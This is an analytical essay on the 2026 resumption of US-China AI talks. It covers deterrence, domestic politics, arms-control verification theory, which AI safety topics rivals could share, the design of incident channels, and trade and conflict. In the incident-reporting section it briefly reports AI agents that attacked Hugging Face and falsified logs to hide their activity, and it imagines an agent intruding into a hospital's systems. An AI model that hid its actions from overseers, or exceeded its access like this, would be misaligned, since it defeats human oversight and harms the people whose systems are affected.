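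McGuire proposes widening the American lead. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies this year, and that tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China, feeling both far behind and threatened, would then welcome modest limits on American AI and keep its own promises for fear of detection. This might work, but the same pressure would confirm the suspicion that Washington uses safety and security to hold China back, and Beijing could at least as easily leave the talks.

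A large lead could also frighten a rival into starting a war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what happens if other states expect AI to give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every sphere and to keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was, and feared for its survival, might fight to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask how Washington could reassure such a rival that it would not abuse its power.

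An aggressive leader and a peaceful one would make the same promises until they had the advantage. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain an amount G by using the advantage against its rivals. If it first spends S on a show of goodwill, it loses S whether or not it attacks later, so attacking is still worth G more than holding back. Rivals therefore learn little from such spending. A penalty K that falls only on a state that breaks its promise can deter an attack, but only if K is larger than G, and G could be enormous. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which a dominant state might care little about.

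Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They pair it with a "type shift" problem, in which a government's intentions can change when new people take office or when power tempts its leaders. A sincere promise made in 2026 may be little evidence of what a president elected in 2028 intends.

Patell and Guest consider private assurances from diplomats weak evidence, because a government can give them without meaning them. They still think regular meetings are useful, since officials can renew their assurances as governments change and can find out whether the other side believes them. Reassurance is also easier in realistic conditions, where a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would misuse it. A small gain in confidence may then be enough to prevent a war.

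The same uncertainty makes limits harder to agree on. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* points out that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which earlier treaties could cap and inspectors could count. An AI programme that obeys a treaty looks like one that breaks it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the two sides may judge the balance of power differently and both enter a conflict expecting to win. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing would give up less than McGuire assumes by accepting a limit on only the most advanced research.

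### Domestic politics in Washington

A leader who makes an agreement with an adversary risks looking weak, and political scientists have long suspected that hawks run less of this risk than doves. The usual example is Richard Nixon, whose record as an anti-communist protected him when he visited China in 1972. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested the idea with survey experiments in which Americans judged a hypothetical president, described as either a hawk or a dove, who sought better relations with an adversary. They judged the hawk more favorably, because they trusted a conciliatory policy more when it came from a hawk and tended to see a hawk who chose it as a moderate. The hawk kept this advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

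Kreps, Saunders and Schultz examined a later obstacle, Senate ratification, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018). A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so a president who wants arms control must win over some hawkish senators. They argue that a dovish president has to make larger concessions to win those votes, usually by increasing defence spending. Neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel is a treaty, so Trump has not had to make such concessions. He might have to if the talks produced binding limits.

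Trump's conduct in September fits the idea of a hawk's advantage, which is that a president who has loudly refused global rules can deal with Beijing at less risk of looking soft. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of the Washington summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. That same week Bessent proposed an alert system to China. Roytburg took this as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. Trump has not said that he rejected global rules to make dealing with Beijing less politically risky.

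Trump's reputation as a hawk cannot explain the timing, since he was no less hawkish in 2025. Biden, whose manner was different, also opened talks. Comments from senators give only modest support to the idea that party determines whether talks happen. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Republican James Lankford backed the AI talks and Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, while another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, feared that China would use them to steal intellectual property. Three senators are a tiny sample, but their answers suggest that a president of either party could find some support for talks and some opposition.

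The frequency of summits fits the timing better. In his November speech, Bessent said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between their countries, and that no two leaders of the United States and China had ever met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The two leaders planned four meetings in 2026, after only one in 2025. Presidents who meet this often need results to announce, and an AI dialogue requires little of either side. Summits alone are not enough, though, since the 2025 meeting in Busan produced no AI talks.

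Talks that depend on a leader's support can end when that leader leaves office. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of president, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how both governments staffed it. It argues that in both capitals the people who know how to test advanced models lack political authority, while those with authority lack that knowledge, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". As a result, a leader's approval produces a channel for talking but no lasting process.

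The Treasury's role shows the gap between political authority and technical expertise. Bessent has authority and access to the president because Trump had already put him in charge of the trade negotiations from which the AI dialogue grew. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and his staff is small. The government's largest group of experts on testing advanced models is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre cannot block a model's release, and its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

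Bessent has been in an open dispute with the Commerce Department. In November he pointed to its failure to add Megaspeed International, a company linked to a chip-smuggling investigation, to a trade blacklist. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council produced the new chip export rule that Commerce issued that month. In May, Bessent had said that approving chip sales was a matter for Commerce. Asked about disagreements in the cabinet, he said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

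This dispute could affect the AI talks. Bessent now has influence over both the talks and the chip controls, which may make it easier to stop one from wrecking the other. But he needs experts from the department he has been criticising to hold a serious discussion of model testing.

The United States has more to offer in talks than it had in 2024. An executive order that Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, so that security agencies can test them for hacking ability. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the order gives the administration something to contribute. But the scheme is voluntary, and because the tests will be classified, American officials could describe it to their Chinese counterparts only in outline.

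### Institutions and motives in Beijing

The Chinese government has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, industry and science ministries, security services and armed forces all have a stake in AI. A new network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, also brings in technical institutions. Asia Society finds that none of these bodies has clear power to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. An American expert on testing would therefore have no obvious counterpart.

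American accounts of Geneva give China most of the blame. McGuire writes that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chips, and Center says the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Both men worked on the policy for the Biden administration, so they have some interest in this version. Asia Society says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and that generalists staffed the channel. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but it also included officials from the science and industry ministries.

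Geopolitechs offers a less hostile explanation. China's Foreign Ministry gave the lead to its department for North America, not to the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance. This suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. On this reading, the Chinese officials had a different aim from the Americans, and their complaint about chip controls was part of pursuing it. A government with that aim would value talks even if they achieved little on safety, but would quickly drop them if the wider relationship deteriorated.

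Beijing's choice of who would lead its side in 2026 suggests the same. Before the September meeting, one of Reuters' sources said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng might lead the Chinese side but that Beijing might also consider others, such as Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi who sits on the Communist Party's seven-member top committee. Beijing chose He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart, who already ran the trade negotiations. The American decision to put the Treasury in charge may therefore have influenced that choice.

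The talks also help China present itself as a responsible power. Its Foreign Ministry announced the new dialogue on 19 May, when the White House had made no formal announcement. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control" hours after Trump had said he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Roytburg noted that Xi's phrase closely echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. This motive does not rule out real concern. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February, and Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had called in January for official talks to resume. Neither spoke for the government, and with so little open debate about the decision, it is hard to know how much such views influenced it.

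Chinese experts set out what would make talks acceptable. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote on 14 May that exchanges must be mutual and that China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". In an interview recorded the same day, Bessent said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into its approach to AI models and then "roll those out to the world". His promise may have reassured Americans who worried about concessions, but it was almost exactly what Cai had ruled out. The September texts did not address this conflict. They provided for an exchange of views and an incident channel but set no common rules for AI models.

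## What talks reveal to a rival, and which topics are safe to discuss

Officials cannot say much about the dangers of their own AI systems without telling a rival something it could use. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory of arms control on this problem, the transparency–security trade-off. They study limits on weapons, which are harder to agree on than a meeting, but their reasoning also helps explain why governments will discuss some AI risks and avoid others.

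### The least and the most a state can disclose

An arms race costs both sides a great deal, and they could save the money by agreeing in advance on the outcome the race would produce, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete. A state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in, so they ask why states so often refuse.

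In their model, one state could build a new weapon while the other watches for signs of it. A state that cheats spends k and has a probability λ of obtaining the weapon in a given period. Having the weapon would leave it better off by G than being caught and punished. A state that keeps the deal receives a reward, worth at most S, and loses it if the other side discovers the cheating. Discovery comes either from monitors, who detect unfinished work with probability τ, or from the finished weapon, which the model assumes nobody can hide. Leaving out the small discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating does not pay as long as:

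(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of S = 10, k = 1, λ = 0.1 and G = 50, the monitors need at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the work. If the weapon is more decisive and G rises to 80, they need a two-in-three chance. The required chance of detection sets the minimum level of disclosure.

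The danger to the inspected state sets the maximum level of monitoring. Inspectors looking for a banned weapon may also learn where a base is weak or what else it holds. Beyond some point, the watching state would gain more by using this information than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state will not open up that far. A deal is possible only if the minimum level of monitoring is below this maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, both sides would always accept some level of it, however tempting it was to cheat.

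Arms agreements are harder to reach when a weapon is small, quick to make or easy to pass off as something civilian, because inspectors then have to look in more places and more closely. They are also harder to reach when those places hold other secrets. Battleships posed neither problem, since they took years to build, mostly in the open. After the First World War, the naval powers could therefore limit them by treaty and check compliance through spies and newspapers. The same powers never agreed to limits on armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to expose the "bareness of the cupboard".

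When a state cannot prove its compliance without revealing secrets that endanger it, its refusal to be inspected can look like guilt. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both concealed the programmes and guarded him. He had reason to fear inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the war in 2003.

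Negotiators can sometimes make an agreement possible by redesigning inspections to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

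These cases fit the theory, but the theory depends heavily on what officials believed they could safely reveal, and those beliefs can change for political reasons. During the missile talks, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of negotiation and may have changed the Soviet view of how risky inspection was. Vaynman has since argued in her book *Enemies in Agreement* that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible. In such periods, rivals that once relied on informal understandings may sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while those that expect deception may gamble on agreements with intensive verification.

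AI was not much easier to inspect in 2026 than in 2025, when the American–Chinese talks had lapsed. The trade-off therefore does more to explain which topics reached the agenda than why the talks reopened.

AI is also close to the worst case for inspectors. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* points out, yet states have managed to limit aircraft, rockets and nuclear reactors. In its account, the difficulty depends on how easily an inspector can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Monitoring has to be more intrusive when the uses look alike, and it exposes more when the technology is widespread. The same data centre can train a customer-service chatbot and a model that finds flaws in a rival's power grid, so a limit on AI would tend to face both problems.

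### Two illustrations: an incident notice and an inspected training run

Suppose that an AI agent built by an American company accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. To stop Beijing from mistaking this for an attack, Washington would need to say that the agent was American, that nobody had ordered the intrusion, which systems it had entered and whether the company could stop it. Washington would want to keep secret the model itself, the methods the company used to trace the agent, and any flaws in the hospital's software that American systems still shared. The two lists barely overlap, so this kind of accident is safe to discuss. The United States and the Soviet Union found a similarly safe topic in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

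Beijing might distrust the notice, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message. Beijing might then ask for the agent's activity records, which would reveal more about how the model worked. That would narrow the window by moving the minimum towards the maximum. A notice is easier to believe when the receiver can check part of it independently, for example by seeing whether the agent stops when the sender says it will.

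The second example is a limit on training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. If the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size for a year, inspectors would need to know where the large data centres were, how many chips they held and what the chips were computing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could also learn about its hardware, that hardware's weaknesses and the security systems around it. In China, they could find out how many foreign chips the country had, which Beijing might guard as closely as Britain guarded the state of its stocks.

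Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret training run is so valuable that monitors need a two-in-three chance of detecting it. Satellite images and electricity records give them a one-in-three chance. Full inspection would give them more than enough, but the inspected government believes that any monitoring with a better than one-in-two chance of detection would expose its data centres to sabotage. No level of monitoring would then satisfy both sides.

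Better tools might make verification safer to discuss. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues describe proposals for hardware that could verify how a data centre uses its chips without depending on the chips' details. They call the development of these methods "nascent", and the hardware would also have to resist tampering by the country that owned the chips.

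### What the United States shared about nuclear safety

American officials have faced a similar choice over technology that makes a rival's nuclear weapons safer. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied their dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments saw the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

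By the 1990s the locks on American nuclear weapons had become more sophisticated, and the Clinton administration decided against sharing them with China, partly because it feared teaching Chinese engineers too much about American weapons. By contrast, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories in that decade as they worked together to protect Russia's nuclear materials. They had already measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment.

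Ding attributes such differences to complexity and trust, according to the summary in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). A government can share a simple safety device by describing it. Sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, which could expose each side's sensitive information, so neither will begin without a good deal of trust.

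Trust between American and Chinese nuclear scientists took decades to build. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), they began to cooperate after the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States led in every part of the field and China was eager to learn. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories followed in the 1990s, but collapsed at the end of the decade amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs. In 2016 the two countries opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. The dialogue it helped to host there in July 2026 was unofficial.

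With only three relationships to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of trust from their other differences. Russia in the 1990s was poor, friendly and no longer a serious challenger, so the United States had less to fear from helping it. The Chinese case also suggests that a history of technical work together does not protect cooperation when the wider relationship worsens.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) nevertheless sees the history of the locks as a reason for experts to start meeting early, since their contacts may make cooperation possible later. It also warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could make it more capable, and suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting rather than technical matters.

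### Which AI safety topics rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues tried to sort AI safety research by how much harm cooperation on it could do. For each of four areas, they asked whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They relied on their own judgement, supported by technical and historical examples, and did not try to weigh the risks against the benefits.

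They judged verification research (work on ways to check a claim about an AI system) and shared protocols (agreed procedures and standards) to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification can often be limited to claims that both sides already know, and protocols can put existing knowledge into writing. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, can be used for harmful research as well as safety research, and a partner could build a hidden entry point (a backdoor) into it. Evaluations can reveal more than they seem to, because testers try to bring out a model's full ability to find the worst it can do, and a rival could use the same techniques to get more out of its own models.

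The favourable judgement on verification applies to research into methods. Using those methods would reveal more, as in the case of the inspected training run, and one side could secretly build a flaw into the verification tools that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

A topic can be safe to discuss but of no interest to one of the governments. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for shared interests in their 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and drew 430 quotations from them on risks and methods of governance. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences as well as agreement, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases. Two of the researchers rated each topic independently and then settled their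 disagreements.

Researchers found that documents from the two countries overlapped strongly on the risks of unreliable systems and of users lacking information about the systems they deal with. Both countries' documents also favoured using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested groups. The overlap was moderate for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and watermarking, and weak for privacy, liability and controls on inputs.

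A moderate rating for overlap can hide a large difference between the two countries' approaches. One Chinese testing scheme listed hazardous chemicals alongside gambling and pornography as illegal content. Under Biden's executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would add to what someone could already learn online about making a weapon. Siddiqui and colleagues relied heavily on that order, which Trump has since revoked. Since 2024, both countries have paid more attention to what advanced models can do in a cyberattack, so their overlap on dangerous capabilities has probably grown.

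| Topic | Risk of giving too much away, according to Bucknall and colleagues | Overlap between the documents, according to Siddiqui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General standards for reliability and testing | Low if they codify shared knowledge | Strong on reliability; moderate on robustness and adversarial testing |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Part of verification, one of the easier areas | Moderate |
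| Protecting model weights from theft | Low if limited to general standards | Common ground on preventing theft; moderate on cybersecurity overall |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Higher, because test methods can help a rival | Moderate |
| Checking the use of computing power | Research is easier; inspections could expose hardware and security | Weak on input controls |
| Definitions and reporting of incidents | Part of protocols, one of the easier areas | No separate rating |

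The two lists agree most clearly on the first three topics. For example, governments can discuss how companies should guard a model's weights without revealing how any one company does so. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run the model. The two lists are not fully independent, however, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both studies.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend tests for dangerous capabilities as a subject for official talks, while Bucknall and colleagues are more wary of discussing them. The two positions are compatible if officials discuss which abilities to test for and what results should cause alarm, but keep the test questions and techniques to themselves. Bessent hopes to compare evaluation methods with the Chinese, which comes closer to what Bucknall and colleagues warn about, depending on how much detail the experts exchange.

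Most of the safe topics are only loosely related to what worried the two governments in 2026. For example, a standard for labelling AI-generated pictures would not reduce the danger from a model that can hack into banks. Safe topics could give officials a reason to keep meeting, but leaders may lose interest if the talks never address the dangers they care about.

### What an incident channel needs

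Incident reporting is both urgent and fairly safe to discuss, which may help explain why a channel for it was the most concrete AI item in the September 2026 agreement. But a government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows of, and AI companies will usually know first, so Triolo puts domestic reporting duties before the other requirements. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and so miss whatever companies keep private. Even a company may be slow to understand what has happened. According to VOA, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

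Both countries would need such reporting duties. If only American companies had to report, Beijing would receive warnings while Washington received few in return, and Congress would probably not tolerate that for long. The duty would also have to cover companies' internal tests, since some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 began in them.

If the threshold for a warning is too low, minor reports will swamp the channel and reveal a great deal about each side's companies to the other, but if it is too high, neither side will send a warning when one could have prevented a misunderstanding. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover many small intrusions. Chan expects a standard of serious physical or economic harm, which would cover far fewer.

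Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, and it might warn of an attack by criminals, but it is unlikely to report an attack of its own. She also says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The governments would therefore need at least two levels of alert, one for technical staff and one for presidents.

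The staff would have to judge, perhaps within an hour, whether a report was credible and what the other country needed to know. Triolo suggests they could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Neither government has an obvious place for them, because the American testing centre is in a weak position and many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI. Wherever they worked, they could exchange regular test messages, as operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline did.

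Each notice would also contain sensitive information. If an agent had broken in through an unknown software flaw, the receiver could learn from a full report how to do the same. The sender could first share what the receiver needs to stop the damage, and give the technical details only after engineers have repaired the flaw. The governments would also need rules on who may read a notice and how they may use it, because a government will hesitate to send a warning that it expects to be used for lawsuits, sanctions or propaganda.

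### Talks as a cover for spying or delay

Sceptics object that a rival will use the talks to gather intelligence or gain time. Governments do negotiate for advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability as the three main purposes of arms control negotiations, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Spies also exploit access granted for other reasons, as the CIA did with inspections in Iraq.

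The danger is much smaller when officials only exchange views, because they choose what to say and do not open data centres to the other side. Even so, an official who keeps asking about one kind of attack can reveal a worry about it. The United States has more to lose than China from revealing technical detail as long as its models are ahead. China is the more closed state, and Coe and Vaynman argue that a closed state takes a greater risk with any given level of monitoring, because a rival knows less about it to begin with.

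Written standards are not entirely safe either. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have promoted telecommunications standards that suited them and then enforced those standards on foreign companies in China. But they describe such misuse as the exception and say the most influential standards bodies still work well.

As for gaining time, a dialogue that sets no limits cannot slow a rival's laboratories, but it could slow a government's response if officials delayed new controls or ignored bad behaviour to keep the other side at the table. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that American officials are typically reluctant to act on violations and keep to an agreement long after their opponents have stopped. But that argument is about agreements that impose obligations, and the AI dialogue has so far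 created hardly any.

McGuire doubts that Beijing would accept limits but still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reported. The objection is stronger against joint technical work, where Ding's cases suggest that partners need trust before they start. If either government used the talks mainly to collect information, its delegation might keep asking about test methods and security arrangements while reporting no incidents of its own. No public account of the 2024 or 2026 meetings describes this behavior, but the accounts are short and each government wrote its own.

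## Trade between the rivals as a reason and a setting for talks

The AI talks restarted in September 2026 at a round of trade negotiations in New York. The two governments may have discussed AI because both wanted to protect their trade, or the negotiations may only have provided a setting because trade officials were already meeting. Scholars have long debated whether trade reduces tension between rivals, though mostly in relation to war.

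### Costs, signals and expectations

The oldest account is the "liberal peace" hypothesis. As Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin (2025) summarise it in *Rivalries, War, and Trade*, war disrupts trade, so states that gain more from trade have more to lose by fighting. A government that reasoned this way might want an AI hotline for commercial reasons, because if it misread a cyberattack, the resulting confrontation could close a large market to its exporters.

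The usual objection comes from bargaining theory, and James Morrow set it out in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* (1999). If both sides know what each would lose in a breakdown, each can use the other's losses to demand more. Suppose two governments are dividing something worth 100 points, and each expects a breakdown to leave it with 50, less the damage to its trade. If the damage is 5 points each, neither will accept less than 45, so neither can hope for more than 55. If trade then grows until one of them would lose 20 points, that government will accept as little as 30, and the other can ask for 70. The added trade changes the terms but does not make a breakdown less likely. One can still happen if the government making the demand overestimates the other's losses and asks for too much.

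Washington made a demand of this kind in November 2026. It proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that the rate could rise to 40 percent if trade talks collapsed, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said in the article that the United States was using the threat to secure minerals and sales of farm goods, and she did not mention AI.

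A second account treats trade as a source of costly signals. Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that a government can show how much it cares about a dispute, without using force, by letting valuable commerce suffer. Rivals with few economic ties have less to sacrifice, so they have fewer credible signals that are stronger than a diplomatic protest but stop short of a military threat.

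Restraint can also be a signal. Beijing said that new American chip curbs violated the two leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it still renewed its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the renewal was for only two months. Beijing gave up little because it could bring back the ban in late January, so the renewal is better evidence of patience than of commitment.

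Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a dependent state will be peaceful if it expects trade to continue, and dangerous if it expects to lose it. Japan depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States, but attacked in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off the supply. On this account, neither the volume of trade nor its present value is decisive, and two pairs of states with identical trade today can behave very differently because they expect different trade in the future.

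### Does trade reduce conflict?

John Oneal and Bruce Russett produced the best-known evidence that trade makes conflict between states less likely. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997) they used 20,990 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1950 to 1985. They included only neighbours and pairs with at least one major power, since most other pairs have little opportunity to fight. They divided each state's trade with the other by its gross domestic product (GDP) and used the lower of the two figures, because they reasoned that the less dependent state would be freer to start a conflict. Pairs with more trade had fewer militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), which used data going back to 1886, Russett and Oneal estimated that the yearly risk of a dispute was about 43 percent lower for a pair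 well above the typical level of trade dependence.

Katherine Barbieri found nearly the opposite. In *Economic Interdependence* (1996) she examined about 14,000 yearly observations from 1870 to 1938, and concluded that extensive trade ties made disputes more likely. Her period included the First World War, which Britain and Germany fought despite being major trading partners. But she also measured trade differently, as a share of each state's total trade and not of its GDP. The two measures have a simple relationship:

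share of total trade = (trade with the partner ÷ GDP) ÷ (total trade ÷ GDP)

Suppose a closed economy's foreign trade equals 4 percent of its GDP and half of it is with one neighbour. The neighbour's share of trade is 50 percent, but that trade is worth only 2 percent of GDP. In an open economy with foreign trade equal to 80 percent of GDP, a partner with a 5 percent share accounts for trade worth 4 percent of GDP. Barbieri's measure would rank the closed economy as much more closely tied to its partner, while Oneal and Russett's would rank the open one higher. Gartzke and Li, in *Measure for Measure* (2003), traced much of the disagreement to this difference. Closed economies may also be more prone to conflict for reasons unrelated to any particular partner. Oneal and Russett's measure seems closer to what the cost argument needs, because it approximates how much of a country's income is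 at stake.

Their result depends partly on choices that reasonable statisticians make differently. When *Taking Time Seriously* (1998), by Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker, reanalysed the same 20,990 observations and accounted for how long each pair of states had already been at peace, the effect of trade disappeared. Oneal and Russett then found the effect again using other model specifications.

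Bad relations can also reduce trade. Garfinkel and colleagues studied strategic rivalries, in which the leaders of two states see each other as threatening enemies whether or not they fight. They used about 1.85 million yearly observations of pairs drawn from 195 countries between 1950 and 2019. A rivalry reduced trade by roughly 17 percent on average, beyond the effect of current or recent wars. Where rivals quarrelled over three or more kinds of issue, the reduction was between 50 and nearly 70 percent. The effect was greatest during the Cold War, and it was also large for semiconductors. Firms may look for safer partners when they expect a war, and governments may impose tariffs or sanctions.

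When a study finds little trade between hostile states, the hostility may have reduced the trade. Garfinkel and colleagues found no sign that trade had been falling before a rivalry began, which makes it less likely that lost trade caused the rivalries in their data. Trade probably reduces the risk of conflict somewhat for many pairs of states, but the evidence is too unsettled to estimate the effect reliably for two great powers.

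We could not tell from even a dependable number when rivals open talks, because rivals can talk during a dispute. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, so that neither attacks them. They did so again in January 2026, although they had almost stopped trading in 2019 and had fought in May 2025. The dispute studies would count the pair as a failure in 2025, even though one of its most useful channels was still working.

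### Talks with little trade, and trade without talks

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for decades while trading very little. By American figures, their goods trade was roughly $640 million in 1972, when they signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons, and about $1.9 billion in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. US goods trade with China was about $582 billion in 2024. That was roughly 50 times as large a share of US GDP as trade with the Soviet Union in 1987.

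| Year | Pair | Goods trade, approximate | Share of US GDP | What happened to security or AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | US–Soviet | $0.6 billion | 0.05% | First agreements limiting strategic weapons |
| 1979 | US–Soviet | $4.5 billion | 0.2% | Second strategic arms treaty signed in June |
| 1983 | US–Soviet | $2.4 billion | 0.06% | Moscow left the missile talks in November |
| 1987 | US–Soviet | $1.9 billion | 0.04% | Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles |
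| 2024 | US–China | $582 billion | 2.0% | One round of AI talks; Beijing suspended nuclear consultations |
| 2025 | US–China | $415 billion | 1.4% | No official AI talks on record |

The American–Soviet talks did not require trade. In the early years, trade tended to follow agreement on weapons. President Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union two months after the two governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, and the trade agreement of October 1972 came five months after the strategic weapons agreements.

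Copeland's answer is that Soviet leaders wanted American grain, credit and technology in the future and moderated their behaviour to get them. A test came in 1974, when the US Congress tied normal tariffs for the Soviet Union to freedom of emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. If the arms talks had depended on hopes of trade, they should have suffered badly. Relations did worsen in the following years, as Copeland would expect, but the negotiators kept working and finished a second treaty in 1979. The two countries also had a joint commission for questions about compliance, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year whatever happened to trade.

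Rival states could make trade deals even as their arms talks broke down. In August 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new five-year grain agreement. Three months later Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles because American missiles had begun to arrive in Western Europe. Each side wanted the grain trade for its own sake, and neither had made it depend on the missile talks.

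The Chinese case is the reverse, with much trade and little security dialogue. American and Chinese officials held consultations on nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023, the first in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said Beijing had suspended discussion of a second round, and he blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while the relationship had other problems.

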